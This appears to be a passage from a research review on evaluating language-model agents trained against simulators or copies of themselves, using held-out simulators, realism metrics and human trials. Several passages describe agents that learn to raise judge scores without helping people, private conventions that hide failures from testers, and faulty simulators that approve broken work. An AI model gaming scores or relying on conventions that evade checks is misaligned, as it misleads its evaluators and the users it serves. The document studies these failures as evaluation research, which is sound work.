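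Suh and colleagues built a second fine-tuned simulator for testing only. They trained it on a newer WildChat release, in which most people were talking to later GPT models, after removing every conversation that also appeared in the first collection. The table gives the judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test simulator | Untrained assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
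|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 88.5 with that role-player and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The 15.6-point drop shouldn't all be attributed to overfitting, because role-players are easier to satisfy, so scores from different simulators aren't comparable. The untrained assistant, which had no training partner to overfit to, also scored 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned simulator.

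Each row compares the assistants on the same test simulator. With the basic role-player, the assistant that trained with it and the one that trained with the fine-tuned simulator score almost the same (88.5 and 88.7). With the second fine-tuned simulator, which neither trained with, the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator leads by almost 10 points. It also has the highest score in every row, even when the test simulator is another assistant's training partner. It seems to have learned skills that work with many kinds of simulated user, while the assistant trained with the role-player learned some that work mainly with role-players.

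The last two rows show why it can help to change the training data as well. The untrained assistant does equally well with both fine-tuned simulators, so they are probably about equally demanding. But the assistant trained with real openings and the one trained with personas both score 3.5 points lower with the second simulator. The cause isn't clear, but some of what these assistants learned may have been specific to the first collection of conversations.

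### Longer conversations, other judges and larger simulators

The gap between assistants also depends on how long the conversation lasts. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with real openings and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator at each conversation length. When the role-player with real openings was the user, both assistants' scores stayed about the same as conversations got longer. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, both scores fell, and the score of the assistant trained with real openings fell faster. The researchers suggest that this assistant's errors build up when the user sends follow-ups it never saw in training. But the scores at each length come from different conversations, and longer ones may involve harder requests, so accumulated errors may not explain the whole decline.

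Another weakness of the cross-simulator scores is that they appear to come from the same two judges that set the training reward. An assistant that had learned to write what those judges score highly could do well with every simulator. Suh and colleagues address this in a second test with three new judge models. Each assistant reads a real person's messages and the replies they received, then writes the next reply. The judges check that reply against a list of requirements for the conversation. This test has no user simulator, so an assistant can't benefit from a simulator's habits.

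The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the basic role-player, 57.7% with the role-player with personas, and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator. The difference between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and wasn't statistically significant in mathematics or coding. The fine-tuned simulator never trained on these conversations, but they also come from WildChat, so the test may favour an assistant trained with WildChat-like users.

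Moving the role-player with personas from a 14-billion-parameter model to a newer 32-billion-parameter one gave no significant improvement. Using a larger base model for the fine-tuned simulator did help, and the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version met 64.8% of the requirements. A stronger chat model may write better English without behaving more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model can imitate its human examples more closely.

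### The study with 283 people

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. People chose their own topic from a list, so that most would be writing about something they knew. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the one they preferred, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each comparison includes at least 90 people and 450 choices.

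| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, but people had no detectable preference for the trained assistant over the untrained one. People did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, though only modestly (58%, where 50% means no difference).

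The held-out simulators correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. They were less accurate about the benefit of training with the basic role-player. With both fine-tuned simulators, the resulting assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, an improvement people didn't notice. The human study used different tasks and asked for preferences rather than scores, so the results aren't directly comparable. But if the same judges set the training reward and the test scores, the assistant may have learned to raise its scores in ways that people didn't value.

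The study may understate or overstate how well the assistants would do in ordinary use. Both assistants always replied to the same conversation, and people chose the better reply each time, so an assistant that would have led the conversation astray had fewer chances to do so. On the other hand, the fine-tuned simulator had been most useful for writing in the earlier test, so we can't assume that people would prefer its assistant for coding.

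All of these simulators were fixed while the assistants trained, so the study shows that an assistant can overfit to its partner, not that the two can invent a code together. People's comments fit this account. They often found the assistant trained with one of these simulators thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points, which is a complaint about style rather than meaning.

### Nine user models that the agents had never met

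In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, the training and test simulators share a base model. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a newer project at Meta, used more varied test users. The researchers built a simulator by training a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, including 2,155 in which people recorded the reasons behind their messages. They then trained it to reproduce 13 kinds of awkward behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never stated, adding requirements late, or declining to answer a clarifying question.

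They froze this simulator and trained one agent against it, then trained a second agent against GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both agents on eight sets of tasks, three of them new, with nine user models that neither agent had trained with. Five of the user models were general models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were simulators released by other teams.

With all nine users, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5, averaging 29.54 compared with 26.10. The difference ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

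With GPT-5.6, the second agent trailed by 4.25 points, more than its average deficit. If it had mostly learned GPT-5.5's particular habits, we might expect its deficit to be smallest with GPT-5.6, a later model from the same developer. The difference may therefore arise because MIMESIS taught skills that are more useful in general, not just because it avoided fitting the agent too closely to one developer's models.

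Phan and colleagues also tried coaching the agent. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message, and a coaching model used these thoughts and the user's next message to write notes on how the agent could have replied better. Learning from the notes raised the average to 31.09, again with gains for all nine users. This is reassuring because training on one simulator's private thoughts could easily have made the agent more dependent on that simulator.

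These comparisons show which training partner better prepares an agent for unfamiliar simulated users. They don't measure a cross-partner gap, which would also require matched scores. Because all nine test users are language models, the agents could still depend on assumptions about users that hold for these simulators but not for people.

### How closely do simulators resemble people?

A held-out simulator is useful only if it responds to an agent roughly as people would. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators do this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and shop customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

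Their overall score, the User-Sim Index, runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures. Four compare behaviour, such as how polite users are or how much information they give in each message. If a simulator shows some behaviour at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, its score for that behaviour is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. This gives a score of about 48, where 100 is a perfect match.

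The fifth measure, calibration error, compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and average the differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. This catches errors that can cancel out in an overall success rate. If a simulator raised success by 10 percentage points on easy tasks and lowered it by 10 on an equal number of hard ones, the overall rate would match the rate with people, but the calibration error would be 0.10. The sixth measure compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent afterwards.

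| User | Communication style | Calibration error (lower is better) | User-Sim Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B, fine-tuned on real users' turns | 30.8 | 0.140 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators on the index, but still well below people. Simulators tended to give too much information at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe an "easy mode" in which the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators (up to 77.8% of conversations) than with people (63.6%).

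GPT-4o did poorly on communication style, but its calibration was nearly as good as that between two groups of people. Sounding human is therefore a separate quality from making an agent succeed or fail as often as it does with people. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) also ranked several simulators by both standards in *CUEing User Simulators* and got different orders. They point out that a fluent simulator can still abandon its goal or fail to provoke the mistakes that an agent makes with people.

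Fine-tuned simulators do not always outperform prompted ones. Suh and colleagues used UserLM-8B's recipe to train the simulator that produced the assistant people preferred, but on τ-bench UserLM-8B itself did worse than most prompted models and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions, not to more realistic behaviour. Learning from open-ended chats may not prepare a model to play a customer who has to remember a detailed set of facts.

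Newer, purpose-built user simulators may do better. Phan and colleagues report that an agent's τ-bench success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading general models simulated the user, compared with 63.6% with human users. With every purpose-built simulator, the rate was within 10.3 points of the human one. They describe the agent as GPT-5.5, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% human rate with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the gap between simulated and human users would reflect a stronger agent rather than easier users.

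Simulators also resemble some people more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. The simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators underestimated the agent's success with people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

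Asking a simulator to behave more like a person can backfire. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on the differences they had found. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### Can a realism score detect a bad simulator?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether developers can trust realism scores when choosing a test simulator. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and documents, then had a simulator replay them with a new agent. For each normal replay, they made a second one in which the simulator had a deliberate fault, such as pursuing a different goal, stopping early or approving broken work. A useful realism score should be lower for the faulty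 replay.

The researchers tested whether evaluation methods from three earlier studies could detect ten faults. They counted a fault as detected if at least one of a method's measures reliably fell. Two methods detected six faults and the third detected five. All three missed a simulator that favoured one agent, although this changed how the agents ranked. The methods' combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work than for normal ones.

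Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a method that checks whether the simulator ranks agents correctly, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals and manner of the person it represents. It detected all ten faults, but the researchers designed it after seeing where the other methods failed, which makes the result less impressive. When they applied it to six simulators, none was best on all three checks. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that most resembled real users.

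Simulators that approve broken work are a particular problem for testing co-trained agents. If an agent sends a message that makes sense only to its training partner, a person would probably object or give up. A simulator that approves whatever it receives would give the agent a good score, and testers would miss the private convention between the agent and its partner.

### When a held-out simulator can stand in for people

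Held-out simulators are most useful for comparing agents. In the 2019 restaurant study, they ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, and in the 2026 study they correctly favoured the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. They are much less reliable for predicting how often people will succeed or for telling whether training has improved an agent.

As with cross-play between training runs, a poor result is usually more informative than a good one, because the training and held-out simulators may share a fault. This is most likely when both have the same base model, but simulators from different companies can share faults too, since most start as chat assistants trained to be patient and helpful.

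Fine-tuning on real users' messages removes some of these habits, but Suh and colleagues point out that their fine-tuned simulator learned only how people respond to ordinary assistants. As an assistant changes during training, its conversations may become unlike any in the data, and the simulator's replies may stop being realistic. A co-trained agent that had drifted far from ordinary English would cause the same problem in a test. The researchers suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns. This would also make a test more reliable, but the test might miss conventions that take many turns to matter.

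Most of the evidence here is about agents trained with a fixed partner. One exception is the co-trained telephone salesperson described earlier, whose failure became apparent when GPT-5.5 played the customer.

A developer can plant a private convention to check in advance whether a simulator would detect one. The developer takes an agent that uses ordinary English, swaps two words, such as "refund" and "exchange", in all its messages, and reruns the test. If the score hardly changes, the simulator isn't relying on those words as a person would, and it would probably miss a real private convention too. The tasks must depend on the difference between the two words, because otherwise the swap wouldn't lower the score even with a careful reader.

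Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that claims about real users must be checked with people, even when several simulators agree. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people test the agents on a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order.

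## How do co-trained agents perform with human partners?

In a live test, people replace the agent's training partner and do the task in real time. Unlike most simulators, they don't share the agent's habits. They also repair conversations by rephrasing, guessing or taking over the task. A good score can therefore reflect their effort as well as the agent's clarity, and a well-designed test separates these two effects.

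### Setting up a live test

The human test should use the same tasks, time limits and scoring as the matched test. Otherwise, the two scores may differ only because one set of tasks was harder.

A test with human partners also needs the untrained agent as a control. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), GPT-3.5 played a cooperative negotiation game before any training on it. It averaged 0.7 points with a copy of itself and 4.6 with people, who helped it recover from mistakes by suggesting which objects to propose. A researcher who tested only the trained agent would attribute points to training that came from the human partners' help.

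It is hard to keep human partners from helping the agent. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents against a fixed simulator and asked five PhD students to play the user in two games without giving away the answers. The students sometimes gave hints anyway, and the agents tended to do better with them than with the simulator.

Researchers comparing two agents should test them at the same time, assign players to them at random, and not tell players which agent they have. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) measured how much an agent's score can rise because players adapt. In their game, a person writes instructions and an agent carries them out in a 3D world to collect cards. The agent learned from players' feedback over eleven rounds, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Suhr and Artzi then ran the first and last agents side by side.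 The first agent had not changed, but it now scored 70.4% because players had adapted to the game and the agent. Suhr and Artzi attribute roughly a fifth of the total improvement to this adaptation.

The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check on an agent that picks out abstract shapes from a person's descriptions. The first version's success rate was 31% at the start and 33% when they redeployed it several rounds later. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) found no significant effect when the agent wrote instructions and people followed them. All three agents learned from people rather than from a co-trained partner, but a live test of a co-trained agent has the same problem if the trained version always comes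 last.

Mixing several agents in one session makes it harder for players to learn any one agent's code, which is why Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from different speakers. In a second experiment, Suhr and Artzi assigned each player a random order of agents to cycle through. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* picks an agent at random for each short conversation in an online game. This 2020 study also records whether the player goes on to another conversation, which is a simple way to detect people giving up. With mixing, though, someone who has just played with a confusing agent may be more cautious with the next one. Random ordering spreads this effect across the agents.

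Pay can change the result too. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues had people negotiate with each other over books, hats and balls, and gave a bonus only for the maximum score. Liao and colleagues found that this encouraged players to end games quickly, because they earned more by playing more games than by playing well. Liao and colleagues therefore paid for every point instead. If the 2017 bonus also applied when people played against the trained negotiators, it may explain some of the cases where people walked away without a deal.

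But a bonus that depends on the team's score can penalise a person for the agent's mistakes. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, therefore paid people a base of $5 for ten games and at most $3 in bonuses. They discarded the data from people who left before finishing all ten, about a quarter of those who started. This could hide a failure if people gave up more often with one agent, which counting abandoned games as losses would avoid.

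### First contact and repeated play

A first-contact test uses only a person's first game with an agent, so it measures whether ordinary English and the task instructions are enough to understand the agent. Repeated play measures whether people can learn the agent's habits. Someone who plays many rounds with the speaker that sent "Mike has a hat" might notice that it sends this message only when the hat is yellow. Their score would then rise even though the agent's language was as private as before.

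This comparison also needs the untrained agent, because people get better at the task with practice. If scores rise equally with both agents, players have probably learned the game. If scores start lower with the co-trained agent and then catch up, players have probably learned its conventions. If scores with the co-trained agent stay low, its conventions may be too hard for people to learn, or the agent may be bad at the task.

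Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each person to ten games, citing earlier evidence that people predict an agent's answers better as they become familiar with it. The limit makes familiarity equal across players but doesn't remove it. Researchers who want to measure how people perform with an unfamiliar agent can report the first game separately, but they then need many more people.

Repeated play is harder to interpret when the agent also learns during the session, because either partner can cause the improvement. In *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019), 57 people described pictures to an artificial listener that kept adjusting to the way they talked. The listener began far less accurate than a human but improved quickly. Researchers can separate the effects of the two partners by adding an experimental arm with a frozen copy of the agent.

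### GuessWhich

The earliest direct comparison used a pair of neural networks that Das and colleagues had co-trained in 2017. One bot asked questions about a secret photograph, and the other, which could see it, answered. Both first learned from human conversations about images, then trained together by reinforcement learning. The joint training moved the secret photograph from roughly 1,000th to 500th in the questioner's ranking of about 10,000 images.

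Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a game called GuessWhich to test whether the answerer had also become more useful to people. A person sees a set of similar photographs and a machine-written caption of the secret one, then asks the answerer nine questions. The person then clicks on photographs until they find the secret one, and the number of clicks is the score. The researchers compared the co-trained answerer with its earlier version, which had learned only from human conversations. Each version played 28 games on each of ten sets of photographs, for 560 games in total.

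People needed 6.86 clicks on average with the earlier version and 7.19 with the co-trained one, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). The researchers also had the bots play with each other on the same task. The table gives the average number of guesses; lower is better.

| Questioner | Answerer before co-training | Answerer after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
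| Bot before co-training | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Bot after co-training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

In a study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, co-training reduced the number of guesses two bots needed together from 5.6 to 4.7, but people working with a co-trained bot saw no improvement. They conclude that better performance between AIs does not seem to predict better performance with people.

The table supports a narrower conclusion, because almost all of the bots' improvement came from the questioner. Replacing the old answerer with the co-trained one saved 0.3 guesses with the old questioner and none with the new one. The human test replaced the questioner with a person, so little of the improvement could carry over to games with people.

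The co-trained bots also show no sign of a private convention. If they had developed one, the new questioner should have done worse with the old answerer, but it needed 4.7 guesses with either answerer. The study mainly shows that a developer cannot tell from a pair's matched score which of the two agents improved.

The test was also not very sensitive. The 95% margins on the two human averages are about half a guess each, so the co-trained answerer could have been anywhere from 1.1 guesses worse to 0.4 better. People did only about 25% better than random guessing, even with the caption and nine answers. A more informative test would pair the co-trained questioner with a human answerer, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest for future work.

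### GPT-3.5 trained with copies of itself

Liao and colleagues ran the most extensive live test of a co-trained language model. They used Deal or No Deal, the negotiation game from 2017, but varied the reward. Two players exchange messages about how to divide five to seven objects, then each privately submits a list of what they will take. If the lists don't add up to exactly the available objects, both score zero.

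Changing the reward changes how much the players' interests agree. If a player's own items are worth *X* points and the partner's are worth *Y*, the player earns *X* + λ*Y*. With λ = 1, the game is fully cooperative because both players earn the same total. With λ = 0, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive, each player earns only their own points but still needs a deal. With λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

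Two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, and the researchers record each game from both players' points of view. They keep the records that scored above average, fine-tune the model to imitate them, and repeat the process with the new model for up to ten rounds. In the main experiments, they gave the model no human negotiations to learn from, and the method does not explicitly penalize moving away from ordinary English.

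They then recruited about 60 crowd workers, who could each play up to 40 games, and collected 1,175 dialogues between people and models. The scores in the table below are the best that any version reached, and the percentages compare the untrained model with the model after ten rounds. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other division would give one player more without giving the other less.

| Game and measure | With a copy | With people |
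|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, average score | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Cooperative, agreement | 6.8% → 91.0% | 32.7% → 64.0% |
| Cooperative, Pareto-optimal | 5.8% → 89.6% | 16.3% → 38.0% |
| Semi-competitive, average score | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Semi-competitive, agreement | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Semi-competitive, Pareto-optimal | 2.2% → 46.0% | 8.9% → 49.0% |

Scores with human partners rose from 4.6 points to 11.6 after training, which could not have happened if the copies had simply invented a code. This is good evidence that self-play does not always ruin an agent's language. The model's messages also became more accurate. GPT-4 checked them for false claims about an item's value, impossible proposals and broken agreements, and the share with such a problem fell from 24% to 4% in cooperative games.

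Liao and colleagues suggest several reasons why the language didn't deteriorate. Ten rounds may be too few for the copies to overfit to each other, and better language models may drift less. A pretrained model has also learned from many writers, so playing with a copy may be a little like playing with many partners. The experiment doesn't test these explanations separately.

The improvement came mostly from learning to finish the game. At first, GPT-3.5 invented items, contradicted itself and sent badly formatted proposals. In semi-competitive games with people, scores rose with training (a correlation of 0.29), but this trend disappeared when the researchers excluded games without a deal (−0.04). A large gain from finishing more games could hide a smaller loss from partner-specific language.

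A second experiment reduces this problem by starting from a model that could already play. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 300 successful negotiations, then trained it through three rounds of self-play. In cooperative games, its average score with people rose from 11.0 to 11.7 in the first round, stayed there in the second, and fell to 10.5 in the third. In semi-competitive games, when training began with examples from GPT-4, the human score rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds, then fell to 3.6 in the third. The matched score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6 in that last round.

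### Why scores with people fell before the tenth round

In the main cooperative experiment, the model's score with people also peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round. The table doesn't show how far it fell, but the agreement rate allows a rough upper limit. Perfect play would average 15 points per game, so a model that reaches a deal in 64% of games could average at most about 9.6, assuming the successful games were no more valuable than the rest. The copies still reached a deal with each other in 91% of games, so a developer who watched only those games would have seen little sign of the decline.

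Message length is one likely cause. Cooperative dialogues grew much longer during training, perhaps because the copies did better when they shared everything they knew. A copy reads every word, so nothing in training discouraged long messages. Liao and colleagues saw that people sometimes didn't read very long messages in full and then submitted proposals that didn't match. They think human error explains some but not all of the difference in agreement, and add that the model can also be at fault when people don't finish a message.

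If players skim messages, communication can fail without any private convention, because the words keep their ordinary meaning. Researchers could check for skimming by capping message length or by asking players to state the agreed split before they submit it. Having people also play with each other would show how many mistakes they make without the agent. In Chen and colleagues' shape game, pairs of people from the same worker pool succeeded every time, so the agent's failures were not due to an impossible task.

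In cooperative games, the deals reached with people were also less efficient. Only 59% were Pareto-optimal, compared with about 98% of the deals between copies. The copies often told each other exactly what each item was worth to them, which makes the best division easy to find. People may have shared less, or accepted the first reasonable split. In semi-competitive games, deals with people were more often Pareto-optimal than deals between copies (64% versus 48%), so the trained model wasn't generally worse at bargaining with people.

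Chance may account for part of the decline. The 1,175 dialogues covered about two dozen versions of the model, roughly 50 games each, so the 64% agreement rate has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The difference between 64% and 91% is too large to be chance, but the exact round in which scores peaked is uncertain. The peak score tends to overstate how good that version was, because it is the highest of several noisy averages. Liao and colleagues do not describe how they assigned versions to players, so players' practice could also have affected the comparison.

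### The agent that submitted its partner's share

The model developed a clear private convention in the strictly competitive game. Each player is supposed to submit a list of what they will take, but the model learned to list what the other player should get.

Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that the model gets one book and both hats while its partner gets two books and the ball. The model submits its partner's share, "2 books, 0 hats, 1 ball", instead of its own. A copy with the same habit submits "1 book, 2 hats, 0 balls", so the lists add up to the right total and the deal goes through. A person who follows the rules submits their own share, which is also "2 books, 0 hats, 1 ball", so the lists add up to four books and two balls and the deal fails.

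This is the swapped code from the "push red" game, appearing in a current type of model. The model's proposals are fluent and correctly formatted, and its copies reach more and more agreements with each other, but about 95% of preliminary games with people ended without an agreement. The model also failed to improve when paired with GPT-4, so in this case testing with a held-out model revealed the problem before a full human study.

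Liao and colleagues attribute the inverted proposals to a shortage of good examples. Few competitive games ended in a valid agreement, so the training data contained few successes, and some of those happened to use inverted proposals. Fine-tuning then reinforced the habit. Self-play worked much better when the starting model already had a reasonable chance of succeeding without inverted proposals.

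### Human trials since 2025

A limited search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 in which people conversed with language-model agents that had trained together, though it may have missed some, for example among agents built for party games such as Werewolf. The recent human studies it did find, including the one with 283 people, tested agents trained against fixed simulators. *CollabBench* (2026) also sets out to compare a trained agent with its base model in play with people, but the agent trained with a simulated teammate.

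Current co-training work tends to use people to check the scoring rather than as partners. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader and a resisting user in alternation. In one task, the persuader tries to get the user to donate to charity, and the user gets a higher reward for resisting if a judge model rates its replies as rational. On 99 test cases, the persuader succeeded 78.8% of the time with the resisting user, compared with 57.6% for a version trained only by imitation. Much of this gain came from hand-written rules for opening and closing the conversation. Without them, the rate was 62.6%.

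The persuader succeeded at least 73.7% of the time with each of three simulated users, so it had not just learned to persuade one of them. People took part only as annotators, and they agreed with the judge model on 91.8% of 425 turns. This agreement supports the scoring of the simulated conversations, but it doesn't show whether the persuader would persuade a person.

Researchers running such a trial could also measure how much people read into an agent's messages. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) do this for Hanabi in *The Convention Gap*. They use the literal content of the hints and the visible cards to calculate the chance that playing a card will fail, then subtract the actual failure rate. A large difference means that players did better than the literal information alone would predict.

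They applied the measure to older games between people and three agents. With each agent, the cards that people played had a literal failure rate of about 40%. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with an agent that gave informative hints without reasoning about intent, and as low as 14.4% with the two that chose hints to prompt a particular action. A gap between the literal and actual rates doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, since a partner who simply hints at playable cards will also produce a gap. But if a co-trained agent's hints help its training partner far more than they help people, the agent may well be relying on something that people don't pick up.

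### How many games a live test needs

If two agents succeed at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of games needed for each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. When both rates are near 80%, the term in square brackets is about 0.32, which gives the following numbers.

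| Difference to detect | Games per agent |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 63 |
| 10 points | 251 |
| 8 points | 393 |
| 5 points | 1,005 |

With about 50 games per version, Liao and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of around 22 percentage points or more at this success rate. Chen and colleagues had about 330 games per version in each round, enough to detect a difference of about 9 points. Their agent's last improvement, from 77% to 82%, was too small to detect reliably.

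The larger tests are affordable for many projects. Chen and colleagues spent $11,180 on 7,230 games, or about $1.50 each, and Suhr and Artzi spent about $4.70 per game in their longer experiment. At those prices, 1,000 games with each of two agents would cost between $3,000 and $9,500.

The formula assumes that games are independent, but games by the same person are correlated. If each person plays *m* games and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required number of games is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten games per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so detecting an 8-point difference takes about 750 games per agent instead of 393.

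A few very active players can skew the results. In the Hanabi games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. The average difference between predicted and actual failure was 16.4 points when each play was weighted equally and 14.6 points when each person was. Capping the number of games per person limits this problem. Having each person play with both of the agents being compared also helps, because differences in skill between people then largely cancel out.

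## What do human ratings of comprehension and naturalness add?

People who play with an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to language, such as a partner that won't compromise. Asking people about individual messages is cheaper than live play and tests meaning more directly, but the result depends heavily on what the researcher asks.

### Three questions for a reader

A researcher can ask a reader whether a message sounds natural, whether they feel they understood it, or what it tells them to do. A reader would rate "Mike has a hat" well on the first two questions but could only guess which picture was the target, because the sentence was true of both.

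A reader can also be sure of what a message means and be wrong. Most readers would find the proposals in which GPT-3.5 negotiators listed their partner's share clear. The researcher can find the mistake only by asking readers who gets which items and comparing their answers with what the agent intended.

In conversation, people can check whether they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, describe an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he confirms, and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan has not managed to ask his question until he and Barbara both believe that she understood it. Someone rating a message alone has nobody to check with, so their belief that they understood it is untested.

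Only the third question tests shared meaning, because it alone compares the reader's interpretation with the speaker's. Naturalness ratings are still worth collecting. In the study with 283 people, many complained about stiff replies with too many bullet points, which a comprehension test would not have detected.

### A comprehension item

A researcher can turn one round of the picture game into a test item. A human reader sees the message and both pictures, in random order, as the trained listener did. They choose a picture, then rate their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 (highly confident). The researcher scores the choice against the target that the game gave the speaker, not against the trained listener's choice, because the listener can be wrong too.

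The combination of choice and confidence helps to explain a failure.

| Choice | Confidence | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | The ordinary meaning of the message is enough to find the target. |
| Right | Low | The reader guessed, or the message gave only a hint. |
| Wrong | High | The words point ordinary readers to another option, as in semantic drift. |
| Wrong | Low | The message leaves out something an outsider needs, because of pragmatic drift or because it is simply vague. |

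Readers can't tell a vague message from one that uses a private convention. Comparing their scores with the trained listener's on the same items helps to separate the two, because a message that is merely vague should lower the listener's score too.

The test also needs controls. Some readers should get a human-written caption for the same pictures, and others should get the pretrained agent's message. A few should get no message, which shows how often people pick the target from the pictures alone. No reader should see the same pictures twice, because the first message could help them the second time. Adding more pictures to choose from reduces lucky guesses.

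For a negotiation, the item can ask who would get what under an offer, the same question suggested earlier for separating language from strategy.

### People solving GuessWhat?! from machine dialogues

Testoni and Bernardi (2022), in *Garbage In, Flowers Out*, used this kind of test to look for drift. In the game they used, GuessWhat?!, a questioner asks yes-or-no questions to identify a target object in a photograph, and an answerer who knows the target replies. Testoni and Bernardi trained one questioner only on human dialogues. For another, they replaced half of these with dialogues between two bots, which contained repeated questions and wrong answers. Both questioners learned by imitation rather than from a shared reward, so this isn't co-training, but the same test would work for a co-trained pair.

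Each questioner produced a dialogue about each of 140 photographs with fewer than six candidate objects. Four people read 70 dialogues each. They rated the grammar, chose the target and said how confident they were.

| Questioner's training data | Readers found the target | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues only | 66.4% | 3.51 |
| Half human, half machine dialogues | 71.4% | 3.81 |

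Readers did far better than chance, which is 20% to 33% with three to five objects. The difference in confidence was statistically significant but the difference in accuracy was not, so readers felt surer without clearly understanding more.

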